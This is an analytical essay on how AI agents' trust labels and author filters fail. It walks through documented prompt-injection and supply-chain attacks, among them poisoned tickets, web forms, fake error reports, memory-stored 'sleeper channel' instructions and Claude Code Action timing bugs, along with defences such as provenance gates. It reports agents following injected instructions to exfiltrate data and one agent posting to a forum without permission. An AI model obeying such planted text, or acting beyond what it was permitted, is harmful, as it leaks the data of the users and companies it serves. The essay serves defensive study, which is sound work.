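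Some companies already have the same weakness without agents. Verizon reports that in 16% of the organisations in one dataset, an attacker with a low-level account had at least an 80% chance of reaching an important administrator account or system, usually through a chain of badly set permissions. In such a company, an agent adds one more route to several existing ones. It makes more difference in a company that has set its permissions carefully, where it may be the only route.

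### Hostile content from a trusted publisher

The 2,000 accounts also leave out some authors that an organisation trusts more than most of its staff. A developer who installs a coding agent trusts its publisher and usually accepts updates without reading them. An attacker who gains control of the publisher's release process can send hostile content under the publisher's real name.

In July 2025, Amazon published an attacker's code in version 1.84.0 of its Amazon Q extension, an AI assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the extension's build settings relied on a GitHub access token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add the code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's automated process then included the code in the release.

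The added code was meant to start Amazon's agent on the developer's machine with instructions to delete the developer's files and cloud resources. The agent would have received these instructions as if the developer had typed them, so ranking users above tool results would have helped the attacker. Amazon reported that a syntax error kept the code from running and that no customer lost anything. It withdrew the version and released a clean one.

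A check on the publisher's identity would have passed, because Amazon did publish the extension. The mistake came earlier, when Amazon's release process accepted a change as if someone at Amazon had approved it. The change came with a token, but the token proved only that its holder could write to the repository.

An outsider gained the ability to publish software for Cline, a coding agent whose issue-sorting workflow was open to everyone, by writing text for an agent to read. The blog astral100 dates the start of the attack to 28 January 2026, when an attacker opened an issue in Cline's repository with a title made to look like an ordinary report. On 17 February, according to Cline's advisory, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line package. Cline had tried to replace its credentials after a researcher made the weakness public, but a publishing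 token still worked.

The new version added a step that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. OpenClaw is not malicious, and Cline found no other changes to the package, which it replaced within about eight hours. The attacker could have installed something much worse the same way. Cline's users had no practical way to tell from the author that the release wasn't genuine, because it came from the usual publisher through the usual channel.

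It is hard to say how common poisoned updates are. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party, up from 30% a year earlier, but that figure also includes attacks on suppliers that stored the victim's data and attacks that used ordinary flaws in suppliers' products. The two incidents do show that an organisation can be exposed by weaknesses in its publishers' accounts. Amazon's customers could not have known about the token or limited its permissions.

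### Why author filters still lower risk

A defender of author filters could accept everything above and still keep the filter, because a public project may have a few dozen trusted authors and millions of possible strangers. Most strangers risk nothing by posting a hostile issue from a throwaway account, whereas an employee who posts one may lose their job or face prosecution, and the company knows where to find them. Verizon's finding that insiders seldom attack on purpose is consistent with this.

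The filter also slows outside attacks and makes them more likely to leave traces. Stealing an account may set off an alarm, and the victim may notice messages they didn't write. The XZ Utils backdoor took more than two years to prepare, and Freund exposed it within weeks of its release. Few attackers would put in that much work to reach one project's agent.

So if nothing else changes, the filter is a clear gain. But people may respond to a filter by giving the agent more to do. As a second illustration, suppose that 1,000 hostile texts a year reach an agent and that a filter cuts this to 10. Expected harm is N × s × h, where N is the number of hostile texts, s the share that succeed and h the average harm of a success. The filter divides N by 100. If staff then feel safe enough to let the agent make payments and change customer records, and each success becomes 100 times as harmful, expected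 harm is back where it started:

1,000 × s × h = 10 × s × 100h

Even this assumes that the 10 remaining texts are no more likely to succeed than the 990 the filter removed. They may well succeed more often, because whoever sends them has an inside account and can read old messages to learn how the company words its requests. If they succeed five times as often, a 20-fold increase in the harm from each success is enough to cancel the filter's benefit.

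The step from drafting replies to sending payments could easily be a 100-fold increase. Whether filters lead people to take such steps is an open question. Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "always allow", which suggests that people relax their checks for convenience, with or without a filter. An organisation can avoid the problem by deciding what the agent may do as if the filter were not there. It then keeps the whole reduction in hostile texts, but the agent is less useful.

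### When attackers choose the account

The case for filtering by author is strongest when hostile texts come from a random mix of people, most of them outsiders. It is weaker when an attacker studies the filter and looks for the easiest account that will pass it, no matter how trustworthy the average insider is.

Suppose that 1,950 of the 2,000 accounts are too well protected to steal, and that the other 50 have no second login check and a 5% chance each of falling to a determined attacker. The attacker's chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and better protection for the 1,950 wouldn't lower it. A filter that gives every inside account the same label is only as secure as the weakest of those accounts, which are often old, shared or forgotten.

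Finding an account that will pass the filter can be easy. GitHub shows badges such as "Member" and "Collaborator" next to people's comments on public projects, and its filter uses the same information. An attacker can read a few discussions and list the accounts to try.

Some inside accounts belong to programs. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a set of AI agents built for hacking, to search GitHub for secrets belonging to OAuth applications. OAuth applications are programs that a company has allowed to act in its systems, and the secret works as the program's password. The attackers' agents then used the stolen secrets to act inside the companies as those applications. An attacker who searches this way doesn't need to pick a target in advance.

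Deterrence does not work here, because a program cannot be fired. It also does little to stop people who use stolen accounts, since suspicion falls first on the account's owner. Even when the hostile author is a real employee, agents can make it unclear who is responsible. Bishop Fox, a security company, points out that a hijacked agent's actions appear in the logs under its user's name. In Costello's test, the logs would show the administrator copying the confidential ticket. An investigator could still find the hostile ticket and its author, but only by knowing to look for it, and the author could claim to have pasted the text from somewhere without reading it. That claim would be hard to disprove, because many honest employees do the same.

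Attackers can also target employees they can pressure. A company that supplies data to Verizon monitors nearly 270,000 work computers. It found that about 1 in 500 employees had used one to view material that could expose them to blackmail, such as extremist content, which would be about four people in a firm of 2,000. Most will never be blackmailed, and viewing such material doesn't make someone disloyal. But the threat of dismissal may no longer keep a blackmailed employee honest, because they also fear the blackmailer.

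How much an author filter helps therefore depends on who is likely to attack. For a small open-source project threatened mainly by strangers posting hostile issues, it removes most of the danger with few drawbacks. A bank must expect attackers who will spend months getting into one employee's account, and to those attackers the label "internal" mostly identifies which accounts are worth stealing.

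## How outside text acquires a trusted author

An attacker may not need an inside account, because ordinary office software often puts an insider's name on outside text. In trust laundering, low-trust text gains a higher trust label because a trusted system stored, rewrote or forwarded it. A stranger's text enters through a public channel, and a trusted system copies or summarises it. The new record lists that system, or the employee using it, as the author, so an agent that later checks the author treats the text as internal.

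If a help-desk program created a ticket, the lookup correctly names the program as the author, even though a stranger wrote every word that matters. The trusted name helps the attacker a good deal. In tests by Liao and colleagues, a misleading note influenced models nearly twice as much when it was marked as trusted as when it was marked as untrusted.

### One message under two rules

Suppose someone fills in the contact form on the website of the accounts employee's company. The person claims to be from the software vendor and asks for invoice exports to be sent to an additional address. The website files a support ticket through a service account, an account that belongs to a program. An agent summarises the ticket for the support team and saves the main point in its memory.

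The company could label each new text in either of two ways:

- **Latest author:** L(output) = A(w), where w is the account that wrote the output and A(w) is the trust level of that account.
- **Lowest label:** L(output) = min(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ)), where x₁ to xₙ are the texts that went into the output.

| Text | Recorded author | Label by latest author | Lowest label among inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
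| Web form | Unknown visitor | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Support ticket | Service account | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Summary | Company's agent | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Memory entry | Company's agent | Trusted | Untrusted |

The ticket combines the help desk's trusted template with the visitor's untrusted message. Under the lowest-label rule, the ticket and everything derived from it are therefore untrusted. Under the latest-author rule, the message becomes trusted as soon as the service account files the ticket. The later steps only make the message's origin harder to trace.

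The wording is also likely to change along the way. The ticket might read "someone from the vendor has asked us to send exports to a new address too". The summary might shorten this to "the vendor wants exports sent to a new address", and the memory entry might read "exports also go to this address". When the employee next asks the agent to send an export, the agent finds what looks like its own note of a company arrangement.

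Biba's low-water mark applies the lowest-label rule to the agent itself. A lot of business software follows the latest-author rule without anyone having chosen it, because each record stores only one author.

### Support tickets

Help desks bring strangers' text to employees. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) attacked Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. An outsider filed a ticket containing hostile instructions, and a support engineer handled it using an agent connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The agent followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions and copied internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could see it.

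The ticket's author was still an outsider who never had access to the MCP server, but the agent's requests gained a trusted author because they reached Atlassian's systems as the engineer's requests. A simple web search found many companies with public service portals, although that doesn't show how many of them use agents on their tickets.

Waizel and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a longer attack that makes an outsider's text, as well as their requests, appear to come from a trusted person. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a request for a new feature. When a product manager uses an agent to reply, hidden instructions make the agent add a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to a fake internal page. An engineer clicks the link the next day and infects their computer. The comments would presumably appear under the product manager's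 name, so employees and their agents would have reason to trust them.

Copying a ticket between systems can hide who wrote it. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* points out that many companies automatically copy tickets from Zendesk, a customer-support service, into Jira, where developers track their work. Anyone who emails the support address can then get text to a developer's coding agent. If the copying program creates the Jira ticket under its own account, a filter that checks the ticket's author will find that internal account instead of the outside sender.

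Zenity Labs tested what Cursor, an AI code editor, would do with such a ticket. The tests seem to have started with the ticket already in Jira, so they don't show how an email becomes a ticket. Cursor refused an openly worded request for secrets from the code repository, but complied when the ticket used a harmless-sounding word for them. Several attempts to get cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the developer's computer failed before one worked. The credentials were dummies, and the researcher had left automatic approval off, so Cursor stopped just before sending them.

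The stolen data could leave by the same route. Cursor could post it as a comment on the Jira ticket, and if the copying runs in both directions, Zendesk would pass the comment back to the outsider.

Cursor's developers called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to servers that access trusted content. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a developer may well regard the company's own Jira as trusted and would realise that it contains strangers' email only if they knew about the Zendesk connection.

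### Sales forms and error reports

A web form can turn a stranger's message into a company record. The Hacker News (2025) describes ForcedLeak, a flaw that Noma Security found in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. A company can publish a Salesforce form for potential customers, and each submission becomes a sales lead in its customer database. Noma put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked the agent to process the lead, the agent followed those instructions, collected other customers' details and sent them out in a request for an image.

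The request went to a web domain that Salesforce's security rules still allowed, even though its registration had lapsed and anyone could buy it for $5. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce recovered the domain and limited its agents to a list of trusted web addresses. This blocked the route for sending data out but did not change the author label given to incoming text. Leads that attackers had already submitted also stayed in customers' databases, so companies were advised to search them for suspicious entries.

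Forms were a problem again in 2026. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce's Agentforce could treat text from a public lead form as a trusted prompt and return customer data by email. It isn't clear that a list of trusted web addresses would prevent this. Microsoft's Copilot had a similar flaw, with a severity rating of 7.5, involving a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Capsule Security found both flaws, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), and both companies have fixed them.

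Those cases were demonstrations by security companies, mostly in their own set-ups. An attack on Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, is better evidence of what happens in practice. The credential that software uses to send reports to Sentry is often public, so a stranger can use it to send a fake report. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix the reported error, and the agent follows instructions in the fake report and runs the stranger's code with the developer's privileges. The agent did so even when told to ignore such instructions.

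Tenet Security, which discovered the attack, identified 2,388 organisations with exposed credentials. Agents at more than 100 companies ran its test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. Sentry responded with a content filter, which will stop some attacks but can fail when an attacker rewords the report. The fake report looks trustworthy because developers think of error logs as written by their own software.

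### Bots and merged contributions

Software projects have two further routes, although neither seems to have been used in a documented attack on an agent. One is a bot that repeats strangers' text. GitHub's integrity filter raises everything from trusted bots to the approved level, and GitHub Next says the built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot and Dependabot.

Dependabot proposes updates to the outside software packages a project uses. Its pull requests usually quote the new version's release notes, which the package's developers wrote. Under GitHub's rules, those notes reach the agent at the same trust level as a maintainer's comment. To exploit this, an attacker would need control of a package the project depends on. That rules out most strangers, but a large project can depend on hundreds of packages.

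Copilot can also give outside text a trusted author. If it summarises a stranger's issue in a comment, the issue stays at the "none" level, but the summary counts as "approved". An agent that could not read the issue could then read the summary.

Merging a contribution raises an outsider's text even higher, to the top level of trust. The justification is that a maintainer reviewed it, so any part the maintainer didn't read has been laundered. A maintainer who approves a large change may have read the code carefully but skipped the test data, documentation and comments. Files disguised as test data contained part of the XZ Utils backdoor.

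### Messages between agents

When one agent passes a task to another, the receiving agent sees a request from the first agent. In the ServiceNow attack that AppOmni demonstrated, a customer or junior employee wrote the hostile ticket. One agent read the ticket and passed a task to a second agent, which changed the records. A filter on the second agent that accepted only messages from the company's own agents would have let the request through.

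Shi and colleagues warn that one agent's bad output can spread through a whole group in this way, and that tracking provenance therefore matters more as agents are added. Narisetty and colleagues list other agents' output and saved memory among the things an agent should treat as untrusted. That is the safe default, but it removes much of the benefit of having agents work together, because a planning agent would need someone's approval to give another agent a task. Passing on the labels of whatever the first agent had read would be more practical, because a request based only on the employee's own instructions could then stay trusted.

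An incident at Meta in March 2026 looks like another example, except that a person, not an agent, acted on the text. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question from the company forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without permission, though the answer was meant only for the engineer. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours staff could access company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

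This was a failure to judge whether the text was true, not a case of trust laundering. Nobody has reported that an outsider's text played any part. Meta says that a footer identified the post as automated and that the employee's own reply showed they knew this. The Decoder also reports that the post was labelled as AI-generated. The employee relied on the advice despite the accurate label.

The case exposes a limit of defences that check an agent's actions. The agent's only action was to post on a forum, and the damage came from a person who read the post. Narisetty and colleagues note that such defences offer no protection against misleading text, and that the problem will grow as people act on more of what agents write. People also remove the labels that show who wrote a text. If the employee had copied the advice into the team's manual, the next agent to read it would have seen an employee's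 name on it.

### Memory and sleeper channels

An attack stored in an agent's memory can take effect weeks later. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) study agents such as OpenClaw that run continuously under their owner's identity, with access to messages, memory, scheduled jobs and the computer's command line. They call an attack a sleeper channel if untrusted text persists in such an agent and takes effect later, often through a different service, after the attacker has gone. The text might persist as a memory, a scheduled job, a changed file or a skill (a reusable procedure the agent can write for itself).

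The paper's main example starts with an email recommending a daily health check for the owner's computer. The email includes a web address for receiving the results, and the attacker owns that address. The agent summarises the email and stores the summary, including the address, in its memory. Days later, the owner asks for the health check from that email. The agent retrieves the summary and creates a scheduled job that sends the results to the attacker every day.

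OpenClaw allows only the owner to schedule jobs, and that check passes because the owner did ask for one. The software also requires approval before running some shell commands, but this requirement doesn't cover scheduling or take into account where the data in a command came from. The remaining defenses are a warning in the prompt and markers around outside content, but nothing outside the model acts on either.

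Maloyan and Namiot tested that warning by giving it to an unnamed leading model, along with the stored note inside its markers and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid job that reported to the attacker's address. In the remaining trial, it produced nothing usable. A two-stage version of the test had the same bad outcome in 7 of 10 trials.

The samples are very small, so seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The trials also had no comparison group without the warning, so they can't show whether the warning had any effect. The model was arguably doing what it was told, since the owner had asked for the job described in the email. A careful human assistant might have questioned the address, but many would have set up the job. The owner didn't know that the address came from a stranger.

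### A gate that remembers every source

The proposed defence keeps that information by giving each incoming text a source tag, which records the channel it came through, the person who sent it and the device they used. The owner decides which combinations of person and device to trust. Trusting a whole channel would be too broad, because one chat service carries messages from both friends and strangers.

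When the agent produces something new, the software combines the sources of everything that went into it:

Π(output) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

The bᵢ are the inputs, τ is the tag an input received on arrival, and Π is the set of sources it inherited from earlier texts. With only two trust levels, this gives the same result as the lowest-label rule, because one untrusted source makes the output untrusted. It also keeps the name of that source, so the software can tell the owner whose text influenced the job.

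A gate outside the model then checks every action that leaves the agent, lasts beyond the session or changes something another person will read. If T is the set of trusted sources and Π(a) the set of sources behind action a, the central rule is:

allow(a) only if Π(a) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly this action

The gate also blocks any action whose sources it can't list. The health check's sources include the stranger who sent the email, so the gate blocks the job unless the owner approves it.

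Each approval allows one action to run once and expires after a set time. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the action, including its inputs, settings and destination. The owner approves that fingerprint on a separate device that the model can't send messages to. If an attacker changes the web address, the fingerprint changes and the approval no longer applies.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate never allows an action that breaks this rule, provided seven conditions hold. The hardest to meet in practice is probably that every read and write must pass through the software that tracks sources. A skill that bypassed it would leave no record, so they also require a sandbox around the agent.

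They have built the decision program and connected five of its ten checkpoints around OpenClaw's scheduling code. It passes 42 automated tests, in which it blocks the attacker's job and allows a harmless one that the owner requested directly. These tests show that the program follows its specification, but they don't measure how it would perform on a working agent under attack. They plan a larger study with at least 200 runs for each combination of attack and defence, and will also measure how the defences affect 50 harmless tasks.

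That burden could be heavy because the gate counts everything the model has seen since the session began as a possible influence. Once the agent has read one email from a stranger, the owner would have to approve each message it sends and each file it saves outside its temporary folder.

### Where labels get lost

Even a system that follows the lowest-label rule can accidentally give outside text a trusted label. Microsoft's FIDES normally gives a tool's output the combined label of its inputs. But a developer can declare a label for everything a tool returns, which Microsoft says overrides the inputs' labels. Microsoft intends this option for tools that fetch new data, not ones that transform text the agent already has.

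A developer can easily miss this distinction when writing a tool that tidies up a ticket's text and checks it against the company's customer records. Suppose the developer adds a line of configuration declaring the tool's output trusted because the records are internal. The agent then passes in the visitor's message, labelled untrusted, and gets back a neater version labelled trusted, so the configuration has brought back the latest-author rule.

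Labels based on location have a similar weakness. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental labels for GitHub's MCP server that mark issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. If a company automatically copied public bug reports into a private repository, the copies would be labeled trusted. Microsoft's guarantees depend on labels that an attacker can't manipulate, but here an attacker could get text labeled trusted without altering any label, just by filing a public bug report.

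Labels can also disappear in storage. Microsoft sends them in an optional field of the Model Context Protocol, so programs that don't support labels still work. But if such a program saves the text without the label, an agent that reads the text a month later has only the recorded author to go on. Support for labels is still limited. GitHub's command-line coding agent so far has experimental policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server.

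The hardest gap to close is inside the model. A monitor can see that an agent read ten texts and then asked to send an email, but not which of the ten led it to write what it did. Searching the email for copied phrases would catch an address copied exactly, but would miss a stranger's suggestion that the model had paraphrased or followed without quoting. Narisetty and colleagues consider it an open question whether any monitor could track such influence without access to the model's internals. FIDES and the gate for sleeper channels avoid the question by assuming that everything the model has read may have influenced what it writes.

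### When almost everything is untrusted

That assumption is safe, but untrusted labels spread very quickly under it. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of a company's documents contain outside text and that an agent writes a summary of ten documents chosen at random. The chance that the summary is untrusted is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If another agent then writes a report from ten such summaries, each based on different documents, the report depends on 100 documents. The chance that it is untrusted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Untrusted labels would usually spread more slowly than this, because real documents overlap and outside text tends to cluster in certain folders. But labels only change from trusted to untrusted, and an agent with a long memory keeps adding to what it has read.

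Microsoft acknowledges the problem in FIDES, where one untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Permission to read shrinks in a similar way. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent answers Alex's email after reading a message that Alex and Priya can see and another that Alex and Marco can see. The people allowed to read the reply are those allowed to read both:

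{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore needs approval to send the reply to Marco, which is right if the reply includes Priya's sales figures but a nuisance if it only confirms a meeting. Strict tracking can block a lot of work. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the strict version of CaMeL kept the agent from finishing most of its ordinary tasks.

When strict labels make an agent keep refusing to work, its developer will be tempted to declare a few tools trusted. If the developer does, the agent will treat outside text from those tools as trusted, even though the company's documentation still describes strict labels.

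Finer labels help because if software marks only the customer's message as untrusted, the agent can still freely use the ticket number and date. A separate model with no tools can also read the message and pick an answer from a fixed list, such as billing, technical fault or complaint. Microsoft suggests this kind of restricted output for future versions. A hostile customer could still get a ticket put in the wrong category, but couldn't pass an address or an instruction to the agent through one of these three answers.

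### Endorsement

A company has to trust some outside text in order to act on what its customers and suppliers tell it. The legitimate way to make outside text trusted is endorsement, in which an authorised party deliberately raises the label of one particular text. For example, an employee who sees the web form's request for a new export address can call the vendor on a number already on file and, if the vendor confirms the change, mark the address as approved. The service account that filed the ticket had also raised the request's label, but without checking anything.

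Endorsement and laundering can therefore give the same text the same trusted label. In endorsement, someone with the authority to decide looks at the text, knows where it came from and accepts it for a purpose, whereas laundering raises the label as a side effect of some other job. An employee who forwards an email or marks a ticket as sorted hasn't endorsed its contents, although software may treat either act as an endorsement.

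An endorsement should also cover only what the person saw. The owner in the health-check example asked for the job but never saw the address it would report to. Counting the request as approval of the address would attribute to the owner a decision they never made.

Schemes differ in how much a single endorsement covers. On GitHub, an approval label raises the trust level of a whole issue for every workflow whose settings name that label. A maintainer who applies the label only because a bug report seems plausible also clears the report for any of those workflows that edit code. In Maloyan and Namiot's scheme, an approval permits one exact action and leaves the text untrusted. This is much safer, but each action needs a new decision, and people who face many such requests tend to stop reading them.

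For some tasks, the approval seems to defeat the purpose. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a stranger's email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. The stranger's text has to determine the calendar entry. Current systems ask the user to confirm, so an attacker can try to deceive the user instead of the model. Nobody has a general account of which tasks of this kind an agent can do safely. A wrong calendar entry is easy to delete, so a user might reasonably skip confirmation for calendar entries and keep it for payments.

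Whoever approves the request needs to know where the text started. Microsoft proposes confirmation messages that highlight the origin of untrusted data, which is possible only if every system that handles the data keeps its label. Under the lowest-label rule, the employee in accounts would see that the new export address came from an unknown visitor to the website, and would probably call the vendor. The same message would show the company's own agent as the source under the latest-author rule.

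## How trust labels go out of date

Suppose the accounts employee does call the vendor, who confirms the new address for invoice exports. The employee approves the address, and the agent saves the approval in its memory. Eight months later the vendor goes out of business, its domain registration lapses and a stranger buys the domain. The agent sends the next export to the stranger.

A trust label, such as an employee's approval, records a judgement made at one time, and an agent relies on it later. If the facts change in between, the label becomes stale, meaning it was correct when assigned but is wrong by the time the agent uses it. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" flaw, because a program checks something and acts on the result after it has stopped being true. The gap often lasts a fraction of a second in ordinary software, but it can last for months in an agent with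 a long memory.

### What can change in between

A trust label can go out of date because the author changes. An employee may leave, move from accounting to marketing, or have their account stolen, and on some chat services a username can pass to somebody else. These changes call for different responses. An employee who leaves loses the authority to give the agent orders, but their old notes about invoice exports are no less accurate. A theft casts doubt on everything posted from the account afterwards, but on earlier posts only if the thief has edited them.

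A trust label can also go out of date because the text changes. On GitHub, a stranger can still edit an issue after a maintainer has given it an approval label. GitHub's five rules depend on whether the issue has the label, not on when someone last edited it, so the edited text would apparently still count as approved.

Some trust labels cover sources whose contents keep changing. Srivastava (2026), in *Your Agent Trusts That Wiki. Should It?*, describes an agent that repaired computer systems at night by following instructions on a company wiki. It had permission to restart services and to delete and rebuild groups of servers. The company's security staff soon asked what would happen if someone edited a wiki page. One extra line could make the agent delete servers during an outage, and a content filter would be unlikely to flag it because genuine repair guides contain similar lines. Srivastava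 concludes that someone who consents to a source has not consented to every later version of it. An agent's tools can change in the same way, because the model reads a description of each tool and whoever runs the tool can rewrite that description. Domains also change hands, as the lapsed $5 domain in the Salesforce attack showed.

Finally, a permission can stay in force after the decision to grant it has been reversed. Claude Code has an auto mode, in which the agent asks the user about fewer actions, and an organisation can turn this mode off for all its staff. Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 lists a fix for already-running sessions that stayed in auto mode after an organisation turned it off.

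### An issue edited after the check

Two flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action show that even a short gap is hard to close. RyotaK, who also found the "[bot]" bypass, published the first flaw in June 2026.

When someone mentioned Claude in tag mode, the action checked that person's permission, then fetched the issue and built the prompt. An attacker could edit the issue between the check and the fetch, and Claude would read the new text as part of a trusted user's request. The check had looked up the right account, but the action also relied on the result for text that someone else had added after the check.

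Strangers normally can't edit other people's issues. RyotaK got around this by combining two workflows. Anyone could start Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, and it had a token that could edit issues. Anthropic's documentation treated that permission as extremely limited. The action also posted a summary of Claude's work on a public page. An attacker could open an issue that got Claude to include the token in the summary, wait for a trusted user to ask Claude for help, and then use the token to edit that user's issue. The workflow that answered the trusted user had credentials that the attacker could exchange for write access to the code, so an outsider with no permissions could take over the repository.

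Anthropic responded by making the action ignore edits made after the trigger. For each event, GitHub sends a webhook, an automatic message that includes a copy of the issue at that moment. The action now takes the issue's title from the webhook, according to a commit note in *Claude Code Action*, a copy of the project's code. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.45* lists the same change for the issue's body.

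The webhook doesn't contain the rest of the discussion, so the action still has to fetch the comments. According to another commit note in *Claude Code Action*, the action drops any comment edited after the trigger. The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 1.0.94 contains the fixes.

Dropping edited comments can keep useful information from the agent. If a maintainer corrects a typo in a warning just after calling Claude, the agent won't see the warning. Someone with permission to edit comments could also hide a comment on purpose by editing it.

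### A label reapplied to move the cutoff

The comment filter works only if the action has the correct trigger time. In *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, Jha describes how the security company CodeAnt AI got the action to use the wrong time. CodeAnt tested version 1.0.185, which came out well after the fixes for the edited issue.

A project can set the action to start when someone applies a particular GitHub label, such as "claude", to an issue. Only people with write access may start a run that can change code. People with GitHub's triage role can comment and manage labels but can't change code, and the action correctly refused to start such runs for them. CodeAnt's test followed this timeline:

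| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:59 | The issue already contains a task written by a maintainer |
| 10:01 | The maintainer applies the "claude" label, which authorises a run |
| 10:02 | A collaborator with the triage role posts a comment |
| 10:03 | The collaborator removes the label and applies it again |

The comment didn't exist at 10:01, so the maintainer's run should have left it out. But for label events, the action searched the issue's history for the last time anyone had applied a label with that name, and used that as the cutoff instead of the webhook's time. If the run hadn't done this search by 10:03, its cutoff moved from 10:01 to 10:03, and the comment went into the prompt.

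Let e* be the event that passed the permission check, t(e) the time of an event and t(x) the time at which comment x last changed. The two rules are:

- Intended: include x only if t(x) ≤ t(e*)
- Actual: include x only if t(x) ≤ max t(e), taken over every event e that applied the same label

The permission check and the comment filter received the same event unless someone reapplied the label. The event that sets the cutoff must always be the one that passed the permission check. The action broke this rule when the two received different events, even though each worked correctly on the event it received.

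In the test, the maintainer's task asked Claude to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file and push it to the repository. The collaborator's comment supplied a value but contained no instructions, so a detector trained to find hostile instructions would have found none. When the cutoff moved, the agent pushed a file with the collaborator's value in all three runs. It pushed nothing in the matching runs where the cutoff stayed at 10:01. Applying a label with a different name didn't move the cutoff, and neither did reapplying the same label once the researchers required both events to come from the same account.

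The researchers simulated GitHub's responses and apparently the model's as well, so their test shows that the value could reach a run with permission to push code, but not how often a live agent would act on it. The attack requires a workflow triggered by a label, a collaborator with the triage role, a short delay before the search, and a task that depends on the added text. Anthropic rated the attack's severity at 7.5 out of 10.

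Jha considers matching the accounts helpful but incomplete, presumably because a maintainer who reapplied their own label would still move the cutoff. The more thorough fix is to track one specific event from the permission check to the finished prompt, and to stop the run if more than one event could match.

CodeAnt reported the flaw on 5 August 2026, and Anthropic confirmed it on 13 August. As of 24 August there was no confirmed fixed version, and no fix seems to have been announced publicly by early December. Sood's companion post for CodeAnt, *Claude Code Action Bug*, lists a code change about deriving trigger times among its references but doesn't present it as a fix. In the meantime, projects can restrict who may apply the trigger label and review the output of the runs it triggers before other software uses that output.

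### Checks that used the first user's credentials

The reapplied label worked because the action looked up live information when it needed a fixed record. Lockdown mode in GitHub's MCP server had the reverse problem, because it kept a record of the user when it should have looked up the information again.

Lockdown mode checks whether an item's author has push access or is the agent's own user, and lets the text through in either case. Several people's agents can share one server over the web. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server ran these checks for everyone with the credentials of whoever connected first, until it restarted. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* lists the flaw as present from version 0.22.0 and fixed in 1.1.2.

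Suppose a contractor without push access connects to the server first and a maintainer connects second. When the maintainer's agent reads a public issue, the server may still list the contractor as its user. It would then let the contractor's comments through as if they were the maintainer's own.

Docker Scout describes two further effects. The server relied on what the first user could see to decide whether a repository was private and who had push access to it, so it could give other users wrong answers and let outsiders' text through. If the first user's token expired or was revoked, every later check returned an error until a restart. A company that promptly cancelled a departing employee's token could therefore break the filter for everyone else. It isn't clear whether an agent would then receive unfiltered text or, more safely, no text.

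GitHub merged a fix on 29 May 2026. Its developer, kerobbi, describes the damage more narrowly in *Lockdown mode* (2026), saying that each user's requests still ran with that user's own token and that the shared records did not leak private information. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 6.0 out of 10. The repaired server identifies the user separately for each request. It still shares a cache of which accounts have push access, so an account that loses that access presumably keeps passing the filter until the cache refreshes.

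### Tools that change after approval

People approve tools as well as texts, and updates change those tools. Developers often refer to a GitHub action by a name such as `@v1`, which the action's author can move to each new release in the series. Houwing (2026) notes in *What should @v1 mean?* that it is up to the action's author to keep this name consistent with the fixed releases behind it. A team that reviewed `@v1` in January may be running code in June that nobody on the team has seen.

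Users' trust in the Cline package went out of date in February 2026, when attackers hijacked a release. The package had been sound when those users installed it. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that the hostile version reached roughly 4,000 developers' systems in about eight hours.

Blanket approvals can cover tools that don't exist yet. A Claude Code project can list its tool servers in a file called `.mcp.json`, and Tenable's *TRA-2026-27* (2026) found that the GitHub action automatically approved every server in that file. The action loaded the pull request's version of the project before starting work, so whoever proposed the change could supply the file. Once a privileged user asked Claude to look at the pull request, the attacker's server started without further approval and could reach the workflow's secrets. NVD's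 *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* lists 1.0.74 as the first safe version, but Tenable lists 1.0.78, so 1.0.78 or later is the safer choice.

### The exposure window

The danger from a stale label depends partly on how long agents go on using it. Let D be the time it takes to detect the change and Rᵢ the time it then takes for the revocation to reach copy i of the label. The exposure window for that copy is:

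Wᵢ = D + Rᵢ

The whole organisation stays exposed until the last copy is updated. Suppose a thief takes over a support manager's account at 09:00 on Monday and the company finds out at 09:00 on Wednesday, so D, the delay before discovery, is 48 hours.

| Where the label or its effects remain | Time for revocation to arrive | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | 5 minutes | About 48 hours |
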